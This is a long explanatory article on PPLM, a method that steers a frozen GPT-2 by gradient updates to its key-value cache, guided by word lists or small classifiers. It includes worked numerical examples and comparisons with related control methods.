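# PPLM and gradient-based activation steering: guiding a frozen language model with a small attribute classifier

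## Steering a language model without retraining it

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) is a method for controlling what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The user picks an attribute the text should have, such as a topic, a positive tone or the absence of toxic language, and supplies a small scoring function that measures how well a text shows it. Before each new word, PPLM uses that score to shift the language model's internal record of the text so far. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues introduced the method in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), and in much of the later work on gradient steering, researchers have tried to reduce the computation it needs or make it more stable.

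### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that PPLM's authors steered, holds 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. After "So long and thanks for all", an example from the lecture slides of Stanford (2025), a good model gives "the" a high probability and "aardvark" a tiny one. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these steps:

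p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises log p(x) on a large corpus, so p(x) becomes a distribution over the kinds of text in that corpus. The model computes p(x) as a product of next-token probabilities, which also yield perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per token. A perplexity of 40 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had chosen evenly among 40 tokens at every step. Researchers tend to read lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text, though Dathathri and colleagues note that others have questioned the measure for open-ended writing.

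The last layer of the network outputs a raw score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T sets how sharp the distribution is. When T is near zero, almost all the probability falls on the top-scoring token, and a high T spreads it more evenly. At T = 1, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. Any steering method must ultimately change these logits. Some methods do so directly, while PPLM does so indirectly, by changing the activations that carry information from earlier tokens.

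### Keys, values and the cache

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation and that now underlies nearly all large language models. Each layer of a transformer computes a vector, the hidden state, for every position in the text. Information passes between positions through attention. From each hidden state the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying with learned matrices. To update position t, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position s up to t, divides by the square root of the key length d, and applies a softmax across positions to get weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

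outputₜ = Σₛ wₜₛ vₛ, with wₜₛ = softmaxₛ(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

The keys determine how much each earlier token counts, and the values determine what it contributes. Every layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. A mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so no prediction can depend on text that comes after it.

Because of the mask, a token's keys and values stay the same whatever text follows. Programs therefore store them in a key-value cache, written H, instead of recomputing them at each step. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each key and value is 64 numbers long, so each token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache.

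Engineers use the cache to save time, but PPLM depends on another property of it. Attention is the only operation in the network that mixes positions; everything else treats each position by itself. Whatever influence an earlier token has on the next prediction must therefore pass through its stored keys and values. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proved this formally: the cache and the newest token together fix the next logits exactly, with the same result as processing the whole text again. Dathathri and colleagues write the relation as a recurrence,

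oₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁ = LM(xₜ, Hₜ)

where xₜ is the newest token and oₜ₊₁ is the vector from which the final layer computes the logits.

The cache is therefore the only place to change how earlier text affects the next word without changing the text or the weights. Because the cache consists of continuous numbers, small edits are possible. Dathathri and colleagues describe such edits as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". In *Bottlenecked Transformers*, Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) later trained a second network to rewrite parts of the cache during mathematical reasoning and reported gains of up to 6.6 percentage points on some tasks. However, an edited cache may not correspond to any text the model could have read, and Pakniyat's proof does not guarantee that the logits computed from such a cache will make sense.

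### Three routes to controlled text in 2019

By 2019, large language models could write fluent text, but they modeled only p(x), the distribution of text in general. A user who wants text with a particular attribute a needs p(x|a). Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) gives the example of the prefix "The food is awful", which GPT-2 continued with complaints about rude and lazy staff. A user who wanted the passage to turn cheerful at that point had no simple way to make that happen.

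One solution was to learn the conditional distribution from the start. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put a control code, such as Horror, Reviews or Legal, before each training text, and their model learned to write accordingly. The opening "A knife" leads to a scream under the Horror code and to a four-star product rating under Reviews. These labels take little work to produce, since most follow from the text's source. But training the 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text took about two weeks on 256 cores of a Google TPU cluster. The list of codes is also fixed once training ends. When Dathathri and colleagues looked for codes to match their seven test topics, they found none for the military or space.

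Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, instead took a trained GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and adjusted its weights by reinforcement learning. People read four continuations of a passage and picked the best, a reward model r learned to predict their choices, and the language model then trained to earn a high reward. The full objective for a prompt x and a continuation y was

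R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where π is the model in training and ρ is the original. Averaged over texts from π, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when they agree. If ρ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while π gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The penalty, whose strength β sets, keeps the model from chasing reward into incoherent text, and PPLM uses a KL term for much the same purpose. With only 5,000 human comparisons, readers preferred the tuned model's style to the original's 86% of the time. But each new style needs its own training run and leaves behind another full set of weights.

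Weighted decoding leaves the weights alone and edits the output probabilities. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, used it in a poetry generator, where users moved sliders for sentiment, alliteration, word length and other qualities. Each candidate word w received the score

score(w) = log p(w) + Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(w)

on top of the score of the line so far. A feature fᵢ might be 1 for words on a topic list and 0 for all others, and the slider sets its weight λᵢ. This costs very little, but the attribute has to be expressible as a property of single words. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, tried the technique on a chatbot and found a narrow useful range. With a moderate weight on words related to the user's last message, a question about coffee got the reply "I do, usually at starbucks." With a weight about twice as high, the reply became a string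 of drinks: "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." A strong preference for rare words produced gibberish. The features act on each word's score after the model has computed it, so they can push "espresso" into a sentence that was not heading there.

### What Bayes' rule offers

The joint probability of a text and an attribute factors in two ways:

p(x, a) = p(x) p(a|x) = p(a) p(x|a)

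Dividing by p(a) gives p(x|a) = p(x) p(a|x) / p(a). For a fixed attribute, p(a) is the same number for every text, so

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

The first factor is an existing language model. The second is an attribute model, which takes a finished text and returns the probability that it has the attribute. The two can be trained separately, so in principle a user can pair any attribute model with any language model. A user can also combine several attributes by multiplying in more factors, though this is strictly correct only if the attributes are independent of each other given the text. The attribute model can be very small. "Plug and Play Language Models" argues that recognising positive text is easier than writing it, particularly for a classifier that reads the language model's own hidden states, and the classifiers in the paper had around 5,000 parameters or fewer.

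The formula makes it easy to compare two texts, since p(a) cancels, but it doesn't show how to produce one. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 GPT-2 tokens, so no program can list and weigh them all. A program could sample texts from p(x) and keep each with probability p(a|x), but it would need 1/p(a) attempts on average to keep one. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, that means writing a thousand complete drafts for every success. Uber dismisses this procedure as impossibly slow for rare topics.

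Applying the rule one token at a time avoids the wait. This method multiplies each candidate token's probability by the attribute model's score for the text with that token added. It is a form of weighted decoding, which Dathathri and colleagues built as a baseline for their sentiment tests. Doing it exactly requires a score for every token in the vocabulary at every step. The method also relies on scores for unfinished sentences, although the goal is to control the finished text.

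### Following gradients, first in images

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a calculation. Each slope is how fast the result rises as that number increases. Changing the numbers in proportion to their slopes raises the result more than any other small change of the same size. Neural network software computes all the slopes together in a backward pass, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, starting from the output. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, while steering holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes for a particular input.

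Gradients suit the Bayes factorisation well. In logarithms it reads

log p(x|a) = log p(x) + log p(a|x) − log p(a)

and the last term does not vary with x, so its slope is zero and the unknown constant drops out. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, built an image generator on this fact. Starting from some image x, their basic rule repeats the update

x ← x + ε₁ ∇ log p(x) + ε₂ ∇ log p(a|x) + noise

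in which ∇ stands for the gradient. The ε₁ term moves the picture towards realistic images of any kind, the ε₂ term moves it towards one that a classifier assigns to the chosen class with more confidence, and the noise keeps the results varied. Bayes' rule would have ε₁ and ε₂ equal; Nguyen and colleagues set them separately because that worked better in practice. Setting ε₁ to zero produces what they call "fooling" examples, unrecognisable pictures that the classifier nonetheless labels with high confidence. The same danger exists for text, and it is why PPLM needs something to hold it near p(x).

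The name "plug and play" refers to the freedom to swap the network that guides the generator. The system drew objects from a thousand categories when guided by an image classifier, and it drew pictures to match a written description when a captioning network replaced the classifier. An earlier version of the generator, trained on one photograph collection, could produce ballrooms and jail cells when connected to a scene classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing raw pixels step by step explored the space of images slowly. Their better versions changed a hidden code inside the generator, which then turned the code into a picture.

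That last choice is necessary for text because nothing lies between two tokens such as "awful" and "lovely", whereas the numbers in the key-value cache can change by any amount. Jason Yosinski, who co-wrote the image paper, oversaw the PPLM project at Uber AI with Rosanne Liu. Sumanth Dathathri of Caltech, who led the project and built the system, and Andrea Madotto of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were interns there. The team used the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as p(x) and, before each new token, used gradients to shift its cache toward both the attribute and fluent text.

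PPLM's appeal was largely economic, because it required no training of the language model. Uber put the cost of training one of the largest language models at $61,000 and noted that developers often kept the training data private even when they released the code. Fine-tuning a public model on a small dataset was affordable, but it risked catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys abilities the model already had. With PPLM, a topic given as a word list needed no trained parameters, and a learned attribute needed roughly a thousand. Setting the steering strength to zero restored the original GPT-2.

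PPLM is only loosely based on the image sampler, which Dathathri and colleagues describe as its inspiration. The image sampler repeatedly revises a whole picture, but PPLM takes its steps as it generates the text and does not change a token after drawing it, even if later words make it a poor choice. PPLM targets the distribution given by the product p(x) p(a|x), but its samples are therefore not guaranteed to follow it.

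## How PPLM changes the cache before each token

For every token it generates, PPLM runs the frozen language model to get a score for the attribute, backpropagates from that score to the cached keys and values, and shifts them to raise the score. It then runs the model again on the shifted cache and draws the next token from the result.

### One token, step by step

Suppose the text so far ends with the token xₜ. The cache H holds the keys and values of all the tokens before it, in every layer. The 345-million-parameter GPT-2 stores 49,152 of these numbers per token, so with 20 tokens in the cache, PPLM can adjust almost a million numbers. The perturbation ΔH has one entry for each of them, and every entry starts at zero.

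In the forward pass, the model processes xₜ with the cache H + ΔH and computes its hidden states and next-token distribution. The attribute model then computes log p(a|H + ΔH), where the cache replaces the text x in p(a|x). This replacement is possible because the attribute model takes its input from the language model's calculations. A word-list attribute model uses the next-token probabilities, and a trained discriminator uses the hidden states.

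The backward pass runs from the score down through every layer of the language model and yields a slope for each cached key and value. PPLM uses these slopes to update the perturbation:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a|H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a|H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to ΔH, and the double bars stand for its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The step size α sets how far the cache moves, and the exponent γ sets how strongly PPLM corrects for the length of the gradient. In practice Dathathri and colleagues combine the score with a KL penalty before they take the gradient, so they need only one backward pass for both.

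PPLM repeats the forward pass, the score, the backward pass and the update m times before it draws a token. Repeating these steps helps because a gradient describes the slope only at the current point, and the slope changes once the cache is updated. Dathathri and colleagues report using 3 repetitions for word lists and 10 for discriminators.

After the last update, the model processes xₜ once more with the finished cache and computes new logits. PPLM fuses the resulting distribution with the unsteered one and draws a token from the ten most probable candidates. The whole loop looks like this:

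```
text = the prompt
x = the last token of the prompt
H = the cache of the tokens before x

repeat for each new token:
    p = unsteered next-token distribution, computed from text
    ΔH = 0
    repeat m times:
        run the model on x with the cache H + ΔH
        score = log p(a | H + ΔH) − KL penalty
        g = gradient of score with respect to ΔH
        for each layer l:
            ΔH[l] = ΔH[l] + α · g[l] / ‖g[l]‖^γ
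    logits, H = LM(x, H + ΔH)
    x = token drawn from softmax(logits) fused with p
    append x to text
```

### How far each layer moves

PPLM divides each layer's gradient by its length, using a single length for all the keys and values in that layer, whichever token they belong to. This stops the layers with the largest gradients from receiving nearly all of the change.

The length of a layer's step is α‖g‖^(1−γ), where g is that layer's gradient. If two layers have gradients of length 4 and 0.04, plain gradient ascent (γ = 0) moves the first a hundred times as far as the second. With γ = 1, the setting for discriminators, both move by α. With γ = 1.5, the setting for word lists, the second moves farther than the first, by 5α compared with 0.5α.

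For word lists, Dathathri and colleagues divide the gradient by the largest gradient length seen since generation began, instead of by its current length. They want a word from the list to appear at least once in the passage, not at every position, and a step of fixed length would change the cache just as much where no such word fits. With their change, if the current gradient is a tenth as long as the maximum, the step is a tenth as long as it would be at the maximum. This is intended to make the update smaller where a word from the list is less likely to appear.

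### A worked example

A model with a single attention head and three words in its vocabulary is small enough to follow by hand. The words are "atom", "chip" and "the", and the output layer has one row of numbers for each: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A word's logit is the dot product of its row with the attention output. The cache contains two tokens, each with the value (0, 1) and an attention weight of 0.5. Before any steering,

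output = 0.5 · (0, 1) + 0.5 · (0, 1) = (0, 1)

The logits are therefore 0 for "atom", 1 for "chip" and 0 for "the", and

p(atom) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e⁰) = 1 / 4.718 = 0.212

"The" has the same probability, and "chip" has the remaining 0.576.

Let the word list contain only "atom", so that the score is log p(atom), which is −1.551. Under a softmax, the slope of this score with respect to the logit of "atom" is 1 − p(atom), or 0.788. With respect to any other word's logit, it is minus that word's probability: −0.576 for "chip" and −0.212 for "the". Multiplying each slope by the word's output row and adding them gives the gradient with respect to the attention output:

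0.788 · (1, 0) − 0.576 · (0, 1) − 0.212 · (0, 0) = (0.788, −0.576)

The first cached value enters the output with a weight of 0.5, so its gradient is half of this, (0.394, −0.288). The length of that gradient is √(0.394² + 0.288²) = 0.488. With α = 1 and γ = 1, the step is

(0.394, −0.288) / 0.488 = (0.807, −0.590)

and the first value moves from (0, 1) to (0.807, 0.410). The second forward pass then gives

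output = 0.5 · (0.807, 0.410) + 0.5 · (0, 1) = (0.404, 0.705)

p(atom) = e^0.404 / (e^0.404 + e^0.705 + e⁰) = 1.498 / 4.522 = 0.331

The probability of "atom" has risen from about 0.21 to 0.33, although the text and the output rows are unchanged. The probability of "chip" has fallen to 0.448, and that of "the" has risen slightly to 0.221.

A step of length 1 along a slope of 0.488 would raise the score by 0.488 if the slope stayed constant. The slope flattened along the way, so the score rose by only 0.446. A second step with a recomputed gradient takes p(atom) to 0.47.

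The example moves only one cached value, whereas PPLM adjusts both together. If a single step of total length 1 covers both values, each moves by about 0.71 and p(atom) reaches 0.39. PPLM also adjusts the keys, but here that would have no effect at first because the two values are identical. The output is the same however the model divides its attention between them, so the gradient for the keys is zero. Once the first value has moved, changing the keys affects the output. Raising the first token's attention weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would then lift p(atom) from 0.33 to 0.36.

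### Why only the keys and values move

Earlier text affects the next prediction only through the cache, so most other activations would be poor places for a lasting change. Earlier tokens' hidden states are not used again once their keys and values have been computed. The newest token's hidden states do affect the next prediction, but an edit to the last of them, just before the logits, would alter only one draw and would not be carried forward. Uber gives the same reason in programming terms, saying that the keys and values are the only arrays a program has to update and carry forward.

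PPLM therefore needs existing cache entries to change. If the prompt is a single token, the cache is still empty, so Uber AI's script for the method, *run pplm*, draws the first new token without steering.

This is also what Dathathri and colleagues mean by gradual reinterpretations of the past. The earlier words stay the same, but later positions receive different information when they attend to those words. In the worked example, the first token starts by supporting only "chip" and ends by supporting "atom" more than "chip". With a real model, the effect can look like a new reading of the prefix. When Uber steered the prefix "The food is awful" towards positive sentiment, the text continued, "but there is also the music, the story and the magic!", and became a rave review of a rock musical, with the bad food as a minor flaw.

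The reinterpretation is gradual because PPLM moves the cache by a small amount before each token, so the text can drift towards the attribute over several words. "Reinterpretation" is an analogy, because PPLM uses any shift that raises the score, whether or not the new cache matches a reading that a person would recognise.

### Do the changes last?

PPLM could in principle restore the original cache after each token and start again. It does not. Dathathri and colleagues write the final forward pass as

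õₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁ = LM(xₜ, H̃ₜ), with H̃ₜ = Hₜ + ΔHₜ

where the tilde marks a steered quantity. The model receives the shifted cache and returns it with the keys and values of xₜ added at the end. The result, Hₜ₊₁, is the cache from which PPLM starts work on the next token. Only ΔH goes back to zero, and the next perturbation comes on top of all the earlier ones.

The released code matches this description. Uber AI's script builds a cache from the plain text once at the start, then overwrites it after each token with the cache returned by the steered forward pass. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues explain in their code repository, *PPLM*, that the GPT-2 model and discriminator accompanying the main script differ from those in the paper, and that the best settings differ by a factor of roughly five. The code for the paper's experiments, in a separate folder, carries the cache forward in the same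 way.

A shift also affects the cache entries of tokens that PPLM has not yet edited. When the model processes xₜ, its hidden states after the first attention step reflect the shifted cache. The keys and values that xₜ adds in the second and later layers therefore differ from those the model would have stored without the shift.

Adding one token to the worked example shows the direct effect. Suppose the new token adds a third value of (0, 1), and the model attends equally to all three positions. With the original cache, p(atom) would still be 0.21. With the shifted cache, the output is (0.269, 0.803) and p(atom) is 0.29, before PPLM takes another step.

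The shifts can add up over a long passage. With the paper's sentiment settings (α = 0.03, m = 10 and γ = 1), the updates for one token move each layer's cache by at most 0.3, so the total after 50 tokens could reach 15 if every gradient pointed the same way. The actual total is likely to be smaller because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

For word lists, Dathathri and colleagues limit this build-up by updating only a window of the most recent w tokens, so PPLM modifies each cached pair at most w times. Uber AI's script appears to update the oldest tokens instead, because its mask has ones for the first w positions in the cache and zeros for the rest. These tokens never leave the window, so PPLM can keep modifying them throughout generation.

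Earlier shifts also persist when a user turns the steering off partway through a passage. If the step size drops to zero, which the script allows, PPLM stops adding new shifts but keeps the old ones, so the rest of the text still comes from a cache that differs from the original.

For every token, the script also reruns the frozen model on the plain text, without the steered cache, to get the unsteered distribution for the KL penalty and fusion. This text includes every word PPLM has already sampled, so the comparison is with what GPT-2 would write next after those words. Once a passage is about atoms, even the unsteered distribution will probably favour scientific vocabulary.

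### How much of Langevin sampling remains

Uber presented PPLM as an approximate implementation of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), though with important differences. Dathathri and colleagues more cautiously say their method was inspired by the approximate version of MALA that Nguyen and colleagues used for images. The distinction matters because MALA's samples are guaranteed to follow the target distribution if it runs for long enough.

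MALA starts from a point x and proposes a new one,

x′ = x + (σ²/2) ∇ log p(x) + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². It then computes the ratio

r = p(x′) q(x|x′) / [p(x) q(x′|x)]

in which q(x′|x) is the probability density of proposing x′ from x. If r is at least 1, MALA accepts the proposal. Otherwise it accepts with probability r, and if it rejects the proposal it stays at x.

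The standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, shows why each part is necessary. Its gradient of log p(x) is −x. Without noise, small steps shrink x towards 0, so every run ends at the peak and the samples have no spread. With noise but no rejections, the samples settle into a bell curve with variance 1/(1 − σ²/4), which is close to correct for σ = 0.1 (1.0025) but too large for σ = 1 (1.33). The accept-or-reject test removes this error.

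Nguyen and colleagues kept the noise but dropped the test, because it requires the value of p(x) and their network could estimate only the gradient of log p(x). They acknowledged that accepting every proposal is strictly correct only as the step size approaches zero, but found that moderate steps still gave reasonable images. PPLM omits both the test and the noise. It keeps every update it computes, and neither its update rule nor its released code adds noise.

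| | MALA | Nguyen and colleagues | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds noise to each step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can reject a step | Yes | No | No |
| What the steps change | The whole sample | The whole image, or a hidden code for it | The cache, while the words stay fixed |

The text, the cache and the settings fully determine PPLM's perturbation, so the only randomness is in the draw of each token. Nguyen and colleagues found that image-generation methods without noise tended to converge on one or a few pictures of each class, even from different starting points. An earlier generator of theirs almost always drew the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, as a close-up of a single plant against a green background. PPLM is less prone to this problem because it stops after a few steps and then draws a token at random. Once two runs draw different tokens, their gradients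 also differ.

Adding noise and rejections to PPLM would not restore the guarantee. A Langevin sampler needs a probability density over whatever it moves, but GPT-2 assigns probabilities to texts, not to caches. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem when they switched from pixels to hidden codes, and they trained a network to model which codes were plausible. PPLM has no such model for caches. Its KL penalty depends only on the next-token distribution, so it doesn't penalize cache changes that leave that distribution the same.

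PPLM therefore moves the text towards p(x|a) without sampling from it, which is arguably an advantage for word lists. In the worked example, the score is the probability that the next word is on the list. Conditioning on that event exactly would make the next word "atom" with certainty, and doing so at every position would produce "atom atom atom". One step of PPLM gives "atom" a probability of 0.33, two steps give it 0.47, and further steps would bring it closer to 1. Bayes' rule does not determine where to stop, so the user has to choose α and m by trial.

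## Word lists and one-layer classifiers as guides

PPLM can use any attribute model that has a gradient, and Dathathri and colleagues tested two types. A word list, or bag of words, is enough to steer the model toward a topic. A discriminator, which in their work is a single trained layer, works better for attributes such as sentiment that a word list captures poorly.

### Scoring a topic with a word list

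For a list of words w₁, …, wₖ, the score is the log of the total probability that the model gives them as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log Σᵢ pₜ₊₁(wᵢ)

Dathathri and colleagues compiled word lists for seven topics (science, military, legal, computers, space, politics and religion) from the website Enchanted Learning. The science list has 48 words, including "atom", "experiment", "laws" and "telescope", and the space list has 18. Uber AI's script ignores any word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, because the next-token distribution has no single entry for it.

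Because the formula adds the probabilities, one likely word is enough for a high score. If S is the total probability of the list, the slope of the score with respect to a listed word's logit is p/S − p, where p is that word's probability. Suppose "experiment" has a probability of 0.02, "telescope" has 0.001, and the other listed words have almost none. The slopes are then about 0.93 and 0.05, so nearly all of the push goes to the listed word that was already most likely.

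The formula also counts a word regardless of its meaning in the sentence. The legal list includes "will" and "stay", so an ordinary sentence in the future tense can raise the legal score. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the prefix "The pizza" towards space, GPT-2 wrote about a restaurant with "space to accommodate two additional space spaces".

### Why unlisted words rise too

In the paper's science sample, GPT-2 continues the prefix "The issue focused" with a question about the meaning of life. In the passage, the question has puzzled philosophers, who have tried to answer it with quantum mechanics but must rely on "the laws of nature". "Laws" is the first word from the science list to appear. "Question", "philosophers" and "quantum" come earlier, although the score doesn't reward them.

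Adding a fourth word to the earlier worked example shows how this can happen. The word "physicist" has the output row (0.8, 0), close to the row for "atom", (1, 0). The word list still contains only "atom", and PPLM again takes one step of length 1 on the first cached value. The table compares the result with weighted decoding. Dathathri and colleagues used a version of weighted decoding as a baseline for topics, multiplying the probability of each listed word by 11 before rescaling.

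| Word | Unsteered | After one cache step | After multiplying "atom" by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| atom | 0.175 | 0.254 | 0.700 |
| physicist | 0.175 | 0.234 | 0.064 |
| chip | 0.475 | 0.344 | 0.173 |
| the | 0.175 | 0.168 | 0.064 |

The score's slope with respect to the logit of "physicist" is negative, as it is for every unlisted word. The probability of "physicist" still rises, because the step moves the attention output towards the row for "atom", and the row for "physicist" points the same way. The 345-million-parameter GPT-2 similarly computes all 50,257 logits from one vector of 1,024 numbers, so a change that raises one word's logit tends to raise the logits of words with similar rows. Changes to the cache in lower layers also pass through the layers above, which may shift the topic more broadly.

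Weighted decoding lowers the probability of every unlisted word by the same factor, whether the word is related to the topic, like "physicist", or not, like "the". It therefore cannot make "quantum" more likely before the first listed word appears. After the program draws a listed word such as "atom", the frozen model is likely to stay on the subject, which can bring in related words indirectly.

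The science sample is only an illustration, because GPT-2 could have mentioned philosophers without steering. In *Plug-in Language Model*, Yang, Ma and Cheng (2024) later counted related words that were not on PPLM's lists and found that their frequency rose much less than that of the listed words.

### A classifier on the model's own hidden states

To train a discriminator, Dathathri and colleagues ran labeled texts through the frozen GPT-2 and kept the final hidden state at every position. They averaged these vectors over the whole text to get one vector ō of 1,024 numbers, whatever the text's length. A single layer then turns the average into a probability for each class:

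p(class | x) = softmax(W ō + b)

Training adjusts only W and b. Each class has 1,024 weights and one bias, or 1,025 parameters. The sentiment discriminator has five classes, so it has 5,125 parameters, while a two-class discriminator has 2,050.

The sentiment data came from SST-5, a set of film-review sentences graded on five levels from very negative to very positive. For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues used online comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit. They also trained a clickbait discriminator on Twitter posts.

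Such a small classifier works only if one layer can read the attribute from the hidden states. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) gave GPT-2 the first lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets to complete in rhyme, and gave PPLM small classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings. None of PPLM's completions met all three conditions. The metre and rhyme classifiers were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspected that the last hidden layer did not hold the information in an easily readable form. Their own method used separate networks that read the text itself, and 44% of its completions met all three conditions.

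### Getting a gradient past a sampled token

With a word list, the score is a smooth function of the next-token probabilities, so its gradient is easy to compute. A discriminator instead needs hidden states, and the next token has none until the program samples it and runs it through the model. The gradient can't pass through the sampling step, because a tiny change in the cache changes the probabilities slightly, but the sampled token either stays the same or switches abruptly to another one.

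PPLM avoids the draw by feeding the model a blend of all the tokens. Before its first layer, a language model turns each token j into a vector called an embedding, eⱼ. PPLM weights these embeddings by the steered next-token probabilities p̃:

ẽ = Σⱼ p̃ₜ₊₁(j) eⱼ

If the model gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.6 and "awful" 0.4, the "soft token" is 0.6 times the embedding of "wonderful" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "awful". It changes smoothly with the probabilities. The model processes the soft token as the next input. PPLM then averages the resulting hidden state with those of the passage so far and passes the average to the discriminator. The backward pass runs from the discriminator's score through the soft token and the probabilities to the cache.

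In Uber AI's script, this is the only path the gradient can take, because the script treats the earlier hidden states as constants and processes the soft token with the unsteered cache. The soft token supplies one of the hidden states in the average, so its share falls from a tenth in a 10-token passage to a hundredth in a 100-token one. Dividing the gradient by its norm restores the step size. But PPLM adds the KL penalty before that division, so the penalty probably carries more weight relative to the attribute in longer passages.

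The soft token gives a biased estimate because the network is nonlinear, so the score of a blend generally differs from the average score of its tokens. Suppose two tokens have the one-number embeddings −1 and +1, and the rest of the network computes the score 1 − e² from an embedding e. Both tokens score 0, so changing their probabilities can't improve the average score. But an equal blend has the embedding 0 and scores 1. If the token at +1 has probability 0.75, the blend has the embedding 0.5 and scores 0.75. The gradient then moves the probabilities towards an even split, even though either token would still score 0 when drawn.

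The bias is small when one token has almost all the probability, because the blend is then close to a real embedding. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) uses the same kind of blend to train image generators and argues that the blend suits them because their output distributions are usually highly concentrated. GPT-2's distributions are often more spread out, since many different words can follow "The potato".

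Dathathri and colleagues considered two alternatives, both of which estimate gradients by random sampling. REINFORCE draws a real token x, computes its score R(x) and uses

R(x) ∇ log p̃(x)

as the gradient estimate. The average over many draws is exactly the gradient of the expected score, so there is no bias. But each draw provides evidence about only one token in the vocabulary, so estimates vary widely from draw to draw, and averaging them requires a forward pass for every token drawn.

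Gumbel-softmax also uses a blend, but it first adds random noise gⱼ to each logit zⱼ:

yⱼ = exp((zⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp((zₖ + gₖ) / τ)

The weights yⱼ replace the probabilities in the blend. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) explains that lowering the temperature τ towards zero puts all the weight on one token and reproduces ordinary sampling. At any higher temperature, the input is still a blend, so some bias remains. The noise also makes the gradient vary between draws.

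Dathathri and colleagues rejected both methods because they would slow convergence, which matters when PPLM takes only ten steps per token and starts again for the next one. They also decided against choosing the token with the best discriminator score, because this would make the text less varied and could cause degeneration. They accepted the plain blend's bias because the method is deterministic and requires only one extra forward pass per step. The paper doesn't measure how large that bias is.

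Later research on reasoning models suggests another possible weakness. Some of these models take blended tokens as input instead of words, and *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) describes a finding that they rely mainly on the most probable token in the blend. If GPT-2 does the same, the discriminator's score mainly reflects that token, and the gradient may miss a less probable word that fits the attribute better.

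### Looking one token ahead

Both attribute models evaluate only the next step. The word-list model scores the next token's probabilities, and the discriminator scores the passage plus one soft token. Neither gives a word a higher score for leading to the attribute several words later.

Yang and Klein trained their classifiers to look further ahead by cutting texts off at every point and labeling each fragment according to whether the finished text had the attribute. In one of their samples about space, the model wrote "mysterious ship", which led into a mention of Earth, although "ship" was not on the word list. In a couplet that had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, the model had written seven syllables and added "pretty" before "clear". Writing "clear" at once would have put the rhyme too early, on the eighth syllable.

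PPLM can influence later words because its changes to the cache persist and the topic of the text shifts with them. This may be why "philosophers" came before "laws" in the science sample. But this influence is a side effect of improving the next token's score, so PPLM can't plan a sentence around a rhyme or an ending.

Uber AI's script has a setting for a longer horizon, but it appears to reuse the same soft token at each step instead of predicting a new one. Yang and colleagues, in *Plug-in Language Model*, sampled real continuations several tokens long to guide their cache updates.

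### Moving to another model or another kind of text

A word list works with any language model once a program has looked up its words in the model's vocabulary, but a discriminator works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on. One trained on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 takes 1,024 inputs, so it cannot accept a hidden state of 1,280 numbers from a larger model. Even when the sizes match, another model may use the 1,024 numbers to represent different things. Retraining the discriminator takes little compute, but it requires labeled data and access to the new model's hidden states.

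This also rules out most existing classifiers, which take text as input. An outside network could accept the soft token as input only if it shared the language model's vocabulary, since each probability has to match an entry in the network's embedding table.

The classifier's training text can also differ from the text that PPLM steers. The sentiment discriminator was trained on film reviews but tested on prefixes that included "The potato", "The country" and "The painting". Dathathri and colleagues took its success on these prefixes as evidence that a classifier from one domain can provide useful gradients in another.

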